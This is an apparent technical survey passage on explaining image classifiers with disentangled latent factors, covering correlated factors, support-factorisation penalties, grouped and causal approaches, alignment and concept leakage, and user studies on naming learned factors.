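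These results do not depend on how often each combination of factors occurs. Two objects may usually appear together, as long as each can still vary a little without the other. This is an advantage over methods that assume independence. However, the results are better suited to separating objects than to separating the properties of one object, because properties such as colour and shape affect many of the same pixels and so fail the first requirement. For a picture of a cup beside a spoon, the theory could support the claim that a classifier responds to the cup, but it would not determine whether the classifier responds to the cup's colour or its shape.

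Matthes and colleagues also explain why perpendicular effects alone are not enough to determine the factors. Without an assumption about the distribution of the factors, even decoders that preserve all small distances determine them only up to a shift and a linear transformation, which can include a rotation.

The fourth requirement is hard to train for directly, so the experiments used a simpler penalty that discourages different factors from affecting the same output values. On synthetic data with two, three or five groups of factors, the penalty worked well when the overlap was small. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in poor solutions.

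The first requirement is relatively easy to check by looking for shadows, reflections and hidden objects in the images, and by mapping the pixels that each learned factor changes. The fourth is harder, because checking it means comparing the true factors with every possible way of mixing them.

### Learning from pairs of examples

Pairs of images can supply information that single images lack. Suppose two images show the same object with different hues and the same elongation. In a code with one factor for hue and one for elongation, only the hue factor changes. In the code turned by 45 degrees, each factor changes by the difference in hue divided by √2. A training rule that penalizes the number of factors that change would therefore favor the first code, although both codes fit the individual images equally well.

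This is weak supervision, because nobody has to label the hue or elongation of any picture. The pairs need only share the values of some factors and differ in others. Locatello and colleagues list such grouping information among the promising ways around their theorem, along with data recorded over time and models that interact with their surroundings.

The properties that change within the pairs limit which factors a model can learn to separate. If only hue changes, the model can separate hue from everything else, but elongation and size may remain mixed with each other. Matthes and colleagues cite work that uses pairs of this kind to separate blocks of factors, such as an image's content and its style. A style block is enough to show that a classifier responds to style, but not which aspect of style it responds to.

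The assumption is easiest to check when the user makes the pairs. Software can recolour an image without altering the shapes in it, and a photographer can change the lighting without moving the camera or the object. It is harder to check when the pairs are collected afterwards. Two scans of one patient share most of the anatomy, but the patient's position, the scanner settings and the disease may all have changed between them. If two properties always change together in the pairs, training does not favour giving them separate factors.

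## What happens when the real factors are correlated?

Many properties of real objects are correlated. In portraits, for instance, older people tend to have greyer hair. Because age and grey hair are correlated, a set of independent factors can't include one for each, so an explanation that uses independent factors has to describe the portraits in other terms.

Let age a and greyness h each have mean 0 and variance 1, with

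h = 0.8a + 0.6r,

where r is a remainder, also with variance 1, that covers everything apart from age that affects greyness and is independent of age. The correlation between age and greyness is 0.8. Suppose a classifier looks only at the hair, and its score is h. One possible independent code has a factor for age and a factor for r. Since 0.8² = 0.64, age accounts for 64% of the variance of the score and r for the other 36%. The explanation would name age as the main influence, although the classifier never reads age directly.

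If the variables are Gaussian, other independent codes fit the same portraits equally well and divide the credit differently.

| First factor | Second factor | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Greyness that age does not predict, r | 64% | 36% |
| Age and greyness together, (a + h)/√3.6 | Age minus greyness, (a − h)/√0.4 | 90% | 10% |
| Greyness | Age that greyness does not predict, 0.6a − 0.8r | 100% | 0% |

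The last code attributes the score entirely to greyness, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' influence term would favour this code because greyness alone determines the score. But its traversals are still misleading. Raising greyness by 1 while holding the second factor fixed also raises age by 0.8. The person in the picture becomes older as well as greyer, so a viewer cannot tell which change the classifier responded to.

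### Direct and total effects

The figure of 64% is correct for the total effect of age but not for its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the score when age changes and everything that age causes changes with it. If ageing causes greying, a person who is one standard deviation older has hair that is 0.8 greyer, and the score rises by 0.8. The direct effect is the change in the score when age changes but the hair stays the same, which here is 0.

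The total effect of age shows whether the classifier will give older people higher scores, and the direct effect shows whether it uses signs of age other than greyness, such as wrinkles. Dyeing hair changes greyness without changing age, so someone considering it needs the effect of greyness with age held fixed, which is 1.

Traversing the age factor in the first code measures the total effect. Measuring the direct effect requires lowering r by 4/3 for every unit of age, so that the two changes to the hair cancel. The code can produce the necessary pictures, but only someone who knows the equation for h would know which ones to make.

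The total effect also depends on why the factors are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of body height and foot length, which both depend on age and sex. If neither causes the other, height has no total effect on the output of a classifier that uses only foot length, however strong the correlation.

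### What penalised models learn from correlated data

Many codes fit the data equally well when the true factors are independent, but correlation makes the correct code fit worse than a mixed one. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the prior factorises and the true factors are dependent, no model with one latent factor per true factor can match the distribution of the data exactly. Such a model draws its factors independently, so it generates combinations at the wrong rates, such as too many young people with grey hair. If every portrait reveals both age and greyness, the example's correlation of 0.8 lowers the average log-likelihood of the correct code by at least 0.51 nats per portrait, which is the total correlation of the two properties.

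A VAE's other preferences, such as the one for factors with perpendicular effects, might still outweigh this loss. To find out, Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. They made one pair of factors dependent in each dataset by sampling training images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c_1 − αc_2)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. With σ = 0.2, a combination that misses the line by half the factor's range appears about 4% as often as one on the line. With σ = 0.7, it appears about 78% as often.

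The correlated pairs were object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes, orientation and horizontal position in 2D Shapes, and the two joint movements of a robotic arm. Two further versions of 3D Shapes correlated the object's colour with its size or with the viewing angle.

When size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, the models typically used two latent factors that each mixed both properties. One factor followed the direction in which size and angle increase together, and the other followed the perpendicular direction. The middle row of the table shows the same arrangement for age and greyness.

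To measure the mixing, Träuble and colleagues linked each generative factor to the latent factors that best predicted it, then gradually raised a threshold and removed the links that fell below it. The higher the threshold at which two generative factors still share a latent factor, the more entangled they are. The table gives this threshold for the correlated pair, averaged over 180 models, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

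| Dataset | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, size and angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| 2D Shapes, orientation and position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Robotic arm, two joints | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large in 3D Shapes and small elsewhere, although a version of the score that uses mutual information rises clearly for 2D Shapes, from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 with σ = 0.2. For the robotic arm it rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, so most of the arm's entanglement has some other cause. Träuble and colleagues also found that the usual disentanglement scores, which cover all the factors at once, do not reveal when only one pair of factors is entangled. A user could therefore select a model with a good score and still get a misleading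 explanation of the two correlated properties.

In one closely examined model, the decoder correctly reconstructed large objects at angles that never occurred with large objects in training, even though the latent factors mixed size and angle. The codes of these images continued the grid formed by the codes of the training images. They contained the information needed to separate size from angle, but the latent axes were not aligned with these properties.

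A few labels can help align the latent factors with the true properties. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two entangled latent factors, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true properties, and replaced the factors with the regression's predictions. With σ = 0.2 in 3D Shapes, 100 labels lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. With σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10. The user has to know which two properties are correlated. Linear regression also failed for properties without a natural order, such as colour, and when the correlation had spread over more than two latent factors.

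Training on pairs of images that differ in a single property worked even better, and often gave a perfect DCI score. The pairs kept the correlation, so when size changed, it changed only to a value that was plausible for that viewing angle. These small differences were enough to align the factors.

Labels do not help if the training objective still requires independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full supervision, no model can encode correlated properties in independent parts of a code, and that minimising the mutual information between the parts lowers performance. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead.

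### Beards and gender

Correlations can also enter an explanation after training, when a user looks for a direction that represents a concept. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer trained an invertible network to translate the hidden code of an existing model into independent Gaussian factors. For celebrity portraits, they trained it without labels, then found the direction for "beard" by subtracting the average code of faces without beards from the average code of faces with beards.

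Moving along this direction added a beard to each of four example faces but also changed the apparent gender of three of them. Esser and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

Independent factors cannot prevent this, because a difference between averages includes everything that differs between the two groups. In the code with independent factors a and r, the same procedure for grey hair gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), so a step that raises greyness by 1 also raises age by 0.8. If a classifier's output changed along the beard direction, nobody could tell from these pictures whether it had responded to the beard or to gender. Four faces are too few to show how often this happens, but the same arithmetic applies to any correlated property.

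### Requiring only that every combination can occur

One way to keep age and greyness as separate factors is to require something weaker than independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that the support of the factors factorises. The support is the set of codes that can occur, and it factorises if any value of one factor can occur with any value of the others. In their example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* makes the same assumption in its theorem, and gives the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

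For training, Roth and colleagues turn this requirement into a penalty. For each pair of latent factors, the procedure is:

1. Encode a batch of images and list the values that each of the two factors takes.
2. Form every combination of a value from the first list with a value from the second.
3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest code of a real image.
4. Take the largest of these distances, which is the Hausdorff distance between the real codes and the full set of combinations.

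The penalty is the sum of these distances over all pairs of factors. It covers only pairs because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors. It must be combined with a reconstruction term, because otherwise an encoder could reach a penalty of zero by giving every image the same code.

Suppose colour and shape each take the values 0 and 1. If a batch contains only red circles at (0, 0) and blue squares at (1, 1), each missing combination is a distance of 1 from the nearest real code, so the penalty is 1. Adding one red square and one blue circle reduces the penalty to 0, but the total correlation stays high.

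The penalty can also detect mixed factors. If two correlated properties fill a square with sides of length 1, however unevenly, the correct code has a penalty close to 0 in a large batch. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The corners of the box around the diamond are empty, and each lies 0.5 from the nearest code. This works only because the properties have bounded ranges. Gaussian age and greyness are unbounded, so every invertible linear mixture of them covers the whole plane, and the requirement cannot identify the original pair.

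Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on data with increasingly strong correlations, then measured the disentanglement part of the DCI score on data without correlations. The table gives medians on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Correlation in training | β-VAE | Support penalty alone | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| | One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
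| | One factor with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| 2D Shapes | None | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| | One pair | 9.5 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| | One factor with all others | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Robotic arm | None | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| | One pair | 20.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| | One factor with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The last two columns agree for the robotic arm because the best setting there removed the β-VAE's KL term. The penalty helped in every case, but a score of 16 or 20 is far too low for anyone to name a factor. The gains are also hard to credit entirely to the theory. For the single pairs, Roth and colleagues used σ = 0.1. At that setting, a combination that misses the line by half the range appears about four times for every million appearances of one on the line, so such combinations were practically absent from training, though possible in principle.

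Computing the penalty requires no labels. Its value on the training data correlated with disentanglement scores on the test data, although less closely when the factors were strongly correlated. The penalty may therefore also help users choose between models when the factors in the data are unlabeled.

If the method succeeds, a factor-wise statement describes what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Greyness then has an effect of 1 on the score, and age has an effect of 0. As with the coins that usually agree, influence has to be measured through interventions, because age would still appear to explain 64% of the score in the observed data.

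For this to work, the unusual combinations must appear often enough to learn from. If the portraits include no children with grey hair, the penalty is positive for the correct code and may push training towards a mixed one. The requirement also does not determine the factors alone, because the mixtures in Locatello and colleagues' proof fill the same square. Roth and colleagues rely on the usual tendencies of autoencoders to rule out such mixtures. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* adds its assumption of perpendicular effects.

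### Independence between groups of factors

If two properties are too closely linked to separate, a model can keep them together and separate the pair from everything else. This is the approach of Li and colleagues, whose model is the partially disentangled VAE, or PDisVAE. It replaces the total correlation penalty with

KL(q(z) ‖ Π_g q(z_g)),

where each z_g is a group of latent factors. The penalty is zero when the groups are independent, whatever the dependence inside them. With a single group it vanishes and the model is a plain VAE, while with one factor per group it becomes the total correlation.

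Li and colleagues first tested PDisVAE on 2,000 artificial data points with six latent factors in three independent pairs. All the methods compared reconstructed the data about equally well, but PDisVAE recovered the true pairs most accurately. They then made 805 pictures of a square that could not appear in certain parts of the image, so its horizontal and vertical positions were dependent, but its size was independent of both. PDisVAE put position in one group and size in the other, whereas the β-TCVAE mixed size with position in both of the groups used for comparison.

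In tests on celebrity portraits, the model had 12 latent factors and a varying number of groups. With 12 groups, one factor controlled background colour and could produce only a single path through the range of colours, while two separate factors affected gender. With six or four groups, two or three factors controlled background colour and could produce a much wider range. These observations come from inspecting traversals, since the true factors of the portraits are unknown.

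The user has to choose the number and size of the groups, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be nothing to guide the choice. A group that is too large does little harm if the spare factor stays empty, but it can absorb another property. In the version with four groups, face colour and hair colour shared a group.

Under this approach, a factor-wise statement becomes a statement about a group of factors. If age and greyness are in one group and the background is in another, the explanation attributes the whole score to the first group. This is correct, and it remains correct if training rotates the factors inside the group. But it does not show whether the classifier uses age or greyness, so it cannot separate a direct effect from an indirect one. Li and colleagues consider this unavoidable when properties are statistically dependent, and argue that researchers should stop expecting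 each latent factor to have one meaning.

### A causal graph over named attributes

The most informative alternative is to name the attributes and state how they affect one another. For age and greyness, the graph has an arrow from age to greyness and arrows from both to the classifier's input image. Pearl's three-step procedure then gives an effect for a particular person. Suppose the person has age 1 and greyness 1.1.

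1. Abduction: work out the remainder from what is known. Here r = (1.1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5.
2. Action: set age to 2.
3. Prediction: recompute whatever age affects. Greyness becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9, so the score rises from 1.1 to 1.9.

The rise of 0.8 is the total effect. The direct effect is zero, because the score does not change when the action also sets greyness to its old value of 1.1.

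In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) apply this procedure to images. They train a small network to change the latent code of StyleGAN2, an existing generator of realistic pictures, so that the new picture has the requested attributes. A second classifier checks the attributes, and another term in the training objective keeps the new code close to the old one.

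They report two probabilities for each attribute. Necessity is the probability that an image with the attribute and a positive classification would lose that classification if the attribute changed. Sufficiency is the probability that an image lacking both would be classified as positive if it acquired the attribute. Both describe a classifier's decisions more concretely than a share of variance does.

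Alipour and colleagues explained a classifier of "attractiveness" in 200 generated faces, using six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. As a check, they also explained a logistic regression with known coefficients. Attributes with large negative coefficients, such as baldness, had high necessity scores when increased, while youth and heavy makeup, which had large positive coefficients, had high sufficiency scores when increased.

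The experiments assumed that the six attributes were independent, although moustaches and maleness clearly are not. The network produces codes typical of the requested attribute, and its training objective does not penalise changes to attributes the user leaves unspecified. Alipour and colleagues observe such changes and regard them as a sign of realism. But if adding a moustache also makes a face more masculine, the moustache's score includes some of the effect of maleness. They acknowledge that failing to separate the attributes' effects is a drawback, and they leave a learned causal graph, with direct and indirect effects, to future work.

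A correct graph makes it possible to specify exactly which effect a factor-wise statement refers to. This requires a label for every attribute and causal assumptions that the portraits alone cannot confirm. The same correlation between two attributes could come from a hidden common cause or from one attribute causing the other, and the total effects would differ. Even a correct graph is of little use if the generator cannot change one attribute without changing another.

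### When two factors always vary together

Suppose the correlation is perfect, so that h = a in every portrait. Classifiers that score greyness, age or their average then all give the same outputs on the whole dataset, so we cannot separate the two factors by observation, just as with the coins that always agree.

A generative model trained on these portraits has the same difficulty. It can reproduce all of them with a single factor for ageing, and it has no example of an old face with dark hair to learn the difference from. Two decoders might fit every portrait perfectly and still draw that face differently, or fail to draw it convincingly.

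None of the three alternatives avoids this problem. The single ageing factor meets the support requirement, because the other factor never varies and its one value therefore occurs with every value of the ageing factor. PDisVAE can put age and hair in one group, but the group then has only one effective factor. A causal graph defines the direct effect of age, but the generator must still produce a combination that was absent from its training data. Pairs of images in which the two properties change together do not help either, and Matthes and colleagues' results do not apply, because both approaches require each property to vary without the other.

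Separating age from hair color takes information from outside the dataset. The classifier can be tested on new images, so one well-made picture of an old face with dark hair would show whether it relies on hair color or age. An artist, a rendering program or another dataset could supply the picture.

Strong but imperfect correlations cause a milder form of the same problem. A linear regression that estimates the separate effects of two factors with correlation ρ from noisy scores needs about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many examples as it would if the factors were uncorrelated. This is 2.8 times as many for a correlation of 0.8 and 50 times as many for 0.99.

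## Do people recognise the learned factors as meaningful?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say in their appendix that they do not in general expect the factors their method learns to be semantically meaningful. They make this point while comparing versions of their influence measure. One version conditions on the other factors, which favours factors that become dependent once the output is known, like beauty and historical value in the auction example. Factors without a recognisable meaning may not become dependent in this way.

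An influence score can be correct even if nobody can name its factor, but "z_3 has an influence of 0.9 bits" is of little use to someone who cannot tell what z_3 changes in an image.

An independent factor may not be meaningful to people. It may mix several concepts, like one that makes an object both redder and longer, or match none. The concepts people use are also often dependent. Do and Tran mention beards and short hair, which tend to occur together in men, and conclude that a model should isolate such concepts and learn them one at a time. Li and colleagues give the example of points scattered inside the outline of a butterfly. A point's two coordinates are dependent, but together they have an obvious meaning as its position. A nonlinear code could describe the same points with two independent numbers, but the axes for those numbers would have to curve with the outline of the wings.

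Do and Tran therefore define interpretability separately from independence, and only relative to a concept y chosen in advance. A factor z_i is fully interpretable if

I(z_i; y) = H(z_i) = H(y),

so that each determines the other. They point out that a factor can do perfectly on all three parts of the DCI score and still fail this test, because it may also contain information about something in the image that nobody recorded.

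### Alignment and name transfer

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a problem of communication between a machine and a particular person. Both observe the same image. The machine represents it as latent factors and the person represents it as concepts, and neither set has to match the generative factors. For example, the biological processes that ripen an apple are generative factors, but few people could name them. Nearly everyone uses the concept "redness", although it does not cause the apple's appearance. Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

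Marconato and colleagues call a set of factors aligned with a person's concepts c_1, c_2, … if each factor can be written as

z_j = μ_j(c_π(j), n_j),

where π(j) is the number of the one concept that belongs to factor j, and n_j is independent noise. Every concept must have at least one factor, and two conditions must hold:

- While c_π(j) stays fixed, z_j does not change, even if someone forces the other concepts to change.
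- As c_π(j) increases, z_j always rises on average or always falls on average.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement if the noise terms are independent. Alignment is stronger because it adds the second.

To see what the second condition adds, suppose an object's size varies evenly from 0 to 1 and a classifier outputs "large" for sizes above ½. Let a factor equal the size, except that it swaps the second and third quarters of the range. The factor depends only on size, its values are still evenly spread, and its influence on the output is still 1 bit. But as the factor rises, the size runs from 0 to ¼, then from ½ to ¾, then from ¼ to ½, and then from ¾ to 1, so the output changes from "small" to "large", back to "small", and then to "large". Neither the influence score nor a test of independence would reveal this reordering.

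A VAE is unlikely to learn this exact factor, because its noise pushes nearby codes to decode to similar images. Jumps do occur in other models. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) shows traversals from a model with discrete factors, trained on images of a robot arm. In one, a cube is either on the table or in the gripper, with no positions in between.

Alignment matters because it lets a person transfer names from concepts to factors. Marconato and colleagues imagine a panel with one knob for each concept and a display of the latent factors. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which factor changes and calls that factor "size". In practice, turning a knob means collecting or constructing images with known concepts and passing them through the encoder. Ten interventions are enough to match aligned factors to ten yes-or-no concepts. The matching may take up to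 2¹⁰ (1,024) examples if the factors contain the same information in an arbitrary arrangement.

A traversal works in the opposite direction, changing a factor to show how the picture changes. Even if an encoder's factor responds only to beards, moving that factor could make the decoder change other things. Intervention tests have to check this separately.

Alignment does not require concepts to be independent. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature, so heating it should change both factors. They note that if a model treats the two aligned factors as causally unrelated, raising the temperature factor leaves the colour factor unchanged, contrary to what a person expects. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' causal graph has no arrows between factors, so it would have this problem with any two concepts where one causes the other.

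People can also name groups of factors. A group might encode an object's position as a distance and an angle, while the person thinks of it in horizontal and vertical coordinates. For this to work, the person must be able to anticipate how the group changes, and Marconato and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so for a group that mixed nose shape with sky colour. They suggest user studies to learn which combinations people can follow.

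Perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for people to understand an explanation. People may misread a well-aligned explanation because they are confused or have too much information. An explanation of a classifier for ripe apples needs a factor that matches "red" on apples, but it does not matter how that factor treats blue ones. A version of the DCI score based on linear regression can confirm both conditions for alignment, but it misses nonlinear monotonic relationships. Marconato and colleagues know of no measure suited to dependent concepts, so their definition of alignment is currently hard to apply where it would be most useful.

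### Concept leakage

Even a factor trained on labels for one concept can contain information about another. This is called concept leakage, and it breaks name transfer because the name no longer covers everything the factor represents. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives the example of a "red" factor that also becomes active for a few blue objects. If a classifier labels one of these objects positive because the factor is active, the explanation will be that the blue object is positive because it is red.

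Leakage can be invisible to an ordinary accuracy check. Suppose a factor should record only an object's shape, with 0 for a square and 1 for a circle, but its actual value is

z = shape + 0.01 × horizontal position,

where position runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who checks the factor against the labels will find that it identifies the shape every time. But the decimals also give the position exactly. If a classifier outputs 1 for objects in the right half of the picture and ignores shape, this factor has an influence of 1 bit, which a chart would attribute to shape. The noise in a VAE's encoder would hide such a faint trace, but not a larger one.

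To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues choose a label that should be unpredictable from the named factors. In one test, an encoder learns shape and size from labelled images of centred objects. The objects then move towards the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a second model predicts the corner from the shape and size factors. Leakage is the second model's improvement in average log-likelihood over a model that does not use the factors. For an encoder without noise, it equals the mutual information between the factors and the label.

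Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned factors cannot leak. They also claim that zero leakage means the factors contain no information about the excluded concepts, but the inequality they cite supports only the converse, that factors without this information have zero leakage. For example, if a "shape" factor contains information about vertical position but the test label depends only on horizontal position, the measured leakage is zero. Ruling out leakage therefore requires tests with several labels.

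### Can people work with disentangled factors?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues used a three-step task to test whether people could control a generative model through its factors.

1. The program drew two codes and decoded them into a starting picture and a target picture.
2. The participant changed the starting code with one slider per continuous factor, or buttons for a discrete one, and saw the picture change immediately.
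3. The question ended when the two pictures matched closely enough, at 90% agreement for synthetic data and 75% for handwritten digits. Participants could skip it after 30 seconds of trying, or 45 for digits.

Ross and colleagues used 2D Shapes, the MNIST digits and a dataset of their own called Sinelines. Each item in Sinelines is a curve that adds a straight line to a sine wave:

x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 sin(z_4 t + z_5).

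On the two synthetic datasets, the researchers compared a VAE, a plain autoencoder (an encoder and decoder with no prior), and a model controlled by the true generative factors. On the digits, they compared the VAE and the autoencoder with three models designed to disentangle factors: a β-TCVAE, a β-TCVAE that also received digit labels, and InfoGAN, a GAN that learns to separate digits from style without labels.

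The main experiments used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each synthetic dataset, 15 people did the reconstruction task with all three models. Another 60 did a comparison task with static pictures. For the digits, 105 people each used one of seven models, two of which had ten factors instead of five. Ross and colleagues recorded the share of questions solved, the time taken, how far the sliders moved, the error over time and each participant's difficulty rating from 1 to 7. They also asked 13 students to think aloud while working. The table gives averages for the models with five factors.

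| Dataset | Model | DCI score | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
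| | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On the synthetic data, people clearly did better with the true factors than with the autoencoder's, and the models ranked in the same order by human performance as by DCI score. One student was confused to find that two of the VAE's factors moved an object diagonally. Diagonal coordinates describe position as completely as horizontal and vertical ones, but they were harder to use.

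The evidence for independence penalties alone is weaker. On the digits, the ordinary β-TCVAE beat the autoencoder by 24 percentage points, but a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.01. That is well above the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set to correct for running 435 tests. The strongest results on the digits favoured the model trained with labels. All ten students who tried it found it easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit directly.

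Some of the differences may be larger than they appear in the table. On the digits, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one question. With ten factors, this left 88% of those who used the model with labels but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder, so the weaker model's average leaves out more of the participants who failed. Even the best model was harder to understand with more factors. When asked whether they understood many of its factors, students gave an average of 3.6 out of 5 with five factors and 2.4 with ten.

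Neuroscience offers some indirect support for disentangled factors. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons* (2020) compared latent factors with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that helps recognise objects. The factors of a β-VAE matched single neurons better than the baseline models' factors did. This suggests that the β-VAE's penalty can produce factors that brains also use. But people cannot report the activity of a single neuron, so a match does not give the factor a name.

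### Different factors can depend on the same pixels

If each latent factor represents something different, one might expect the encoder to compute each from a different part of the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested this with β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs. On both MNIST and 2D Shapes, they trained 20 models of each type with β set to 1, 5 and 10. For every factor, they made a saliency map of the pixels that affected its value, then calculated how strongly the maps of different factors correlated.

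Raising β did not reliably make the maps more distinct. The rank correlation between β and the similarity of the maps was −0.15 for MNIST, where the maps became slightly more distinct, but +0.43 for 2D Shapes, where they became more alike. *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* repeated the experiments, found the results reproducible and extended the code to more datasets.

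The maps were also hard to read individually. For each dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar examined the model with the most distinct maps. For 2D Shapes, this was a β-TCVAE with β = 1, which has the same objective as a plain VAE. One of its factors depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on the square's edges in a similar image.

These results do not show that disentanglement failed, because two perfectly separated factors may depend on the same pixels. As Crabbé and van der Schaar explain, an encoder can find both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. The results do rule out saliency maps as a reliable way to name factors, for the same reason that such maps cannot separate colour from shape in a classifier.

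### How factors get their names

Most researchers name factors by looking at traversals. The names they choose depend on which images they start from, because some changes are visible only in certain images. Rotating a circle doesn't change how it looks, and in Sinelines the frequency of a wave is almost invisible when its amplitude is low. Someone who saw only such examples would conclude that the factor had no effect.

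Too few examples can also hide side effects. If a factor changes a second property in 20% of images, five randomly chosen traversals will miss it about a third of the time. With 20 traversals, the chance falls to about 1%.

Researchers also choose which traversals to publish. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) sorts the factors of its VAEs by eye and shows some of the "more meaningful" traversals. It varies each factor from 1.5 times its lowest value to 1.5 times its highest value in a batch of 128 images. A wide range makes weak effects easier to see, but it can include codes unlike those of any real image.

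*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) shows traversals of the six most sensitive of ten factors, starting from a sample image. In the traversals for one comparison model, three factors appear to match three known generative factors, but a scatterplot for the same model shows more entangled relationships. Traversals can therefore make a model's factors look more disentangled than they are.

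Ross and colleagues' comparison task shows that people can easily use static pictures without understanding them. Participants saw examples of what one factor does and judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. On the Sinelines dataset, when shown groups of example pictures, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder's factors and 65% for the true factors. The autoencoder's examples varied so little that people could match them by appearance, and one student described relying on "blind trust" in visual matching. The true factors included angles, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical.

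The layout of the pictures also affected participants' judgments. When the pictures formed a row, participants judged vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved parallel to the row.

Different people may also give the same factor different names. In the think-aloud study, students called one factor of the β-TCVAE "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". If a classifier depended on this factor, a reader given the name "thickness" would think it responds to stroke thickness, while a reader given "closedness" would think it responds to closed loops. For the model with digit labels, students gave the digit factor similar names: "number", "digit" and "class".

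Changing a factor may alter the image too little for a person to see, yet still change the classifier's output. Running the classifier on each image in the traversal can detect this. The factor then matters to the classifier, but people looking at the traversal have no basis for naming it.

Labels can replace some of this judgement. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for models of sequences such as video, notes that properties such as age or hair colour may span several latent factors, and that naming factors by hand is slow and can lower performance. It proposes two automatic methods. One trains classifiers to predict each labelled property from the latent code and finds which factors they use most. The other swaps factors between examples, decodes the results and uses a separately trained classifier to identify which property changed. For one existing model,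 automatic naming raised the score on a swapping task from 0.69 to 0.70 and on a generation task from 0.67 to 0.71. These gains are small, so the main benefit is that it reduces manual work.

Recent user studies mostly test whether people recognise a concept from examples. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw pictures of one concept that a vision model had learned, such as part of an object, and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it, or "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% for two other methods and at most 25% by chance. People could therefore recognise many of the concepts.

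*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three smaller studies of a vision-language model, with 21 to 23 participants each. Participants said which of two explanations they preferred, which concepts were relevant to an image, and how well descriptions fitted it. These questions measure whether an explanation seems appropriate. Neither set of studies asked people to predict how a classifier's output would change if a factor changed, which a factor-wise explanation should let them do.

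### Unnamed factors and the cost of labels

People can use a factor to spot a classifier's mistake even if they have no name for the factor. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier depends on a factor that changes both the brightness of the image's border and the sharpness of a printed marker. No everyday word covers both, but a radiologist who saw the traversal would know that neither should affect the diagnosis. One of Ross and colleagues' students described a similar experience, in which you know what you mean "but there's not an agreed upon word for it".

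This works only if everything the factor changes is irrelevant to the correct answer. If the factor also changed the size of a shadow on the lung, the radiologist could not tell whether the classifier was making a mistake. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment from faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model does. An unnamed factor can be faithful, but without a name, the finding is harder to report or to compare with another hospital's results.

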